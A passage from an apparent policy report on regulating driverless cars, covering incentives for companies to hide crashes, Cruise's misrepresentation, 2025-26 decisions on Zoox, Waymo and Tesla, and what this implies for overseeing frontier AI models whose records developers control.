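The fines alone would do little to deter companies from hiding crashes. Suppose that telling the truth about a crash would lead to a suspension costing $100 million, while a company caught hiding it would face the same suspension plus $2.1 million in fines. A company with more than about a 2% chance of getting away with hiding the crash would, on average, save money by doing so. Cruise might have received a milder response if it had been frank, since misrepresentation was one of the DMV's grounds for suspension. A regulator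 can strengthen the incentive to be frank by making clear that a company can recover quickly from a failure it reports but not from one it hides.

Britain has gone further by making it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it. The recorder in the UN rules should also help, because authorities will be able to retrieve the data in a standard format, though they will still rely partly on the manufacturer to interpret it. A full safety case would not have solved this problem by itself in 2023, because the DMV would still have needed an honest account of the event that would have proved the case wrong.

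### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Regulators continued to approve driverless services after Cruise closed. In August 2025, NHTSA allowed Amazon's Zoox to demonstrate robotaxis that have no steering wheel or pedals, and ended an investigation into whether Zoox had wrongly self-certified them. In November, the DMV let Waymo operate without drivers across much more of the Bay Area and Southern California.

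The DMV also threatened Tesla with a suspension, though over the company's advertising for driver assistance and not a driverless permit. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the term "Autopilot", but gave Tesla time to comply before a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars would take effect. Tesla changed its marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV said it would not impose the suspension.

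Waymo's problem with school buses is a better test of monitoring after approval. Its cars had illegally passed stopped buses while children were getting on or off, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded violations with cameras on its own buses, including some after Waymo thought an update had fixed the fault. Regulators could therefore check the company's account against evidence it did not control. They could seldom do this with a frontier model in internal use, because the developer would own nearly all the records.
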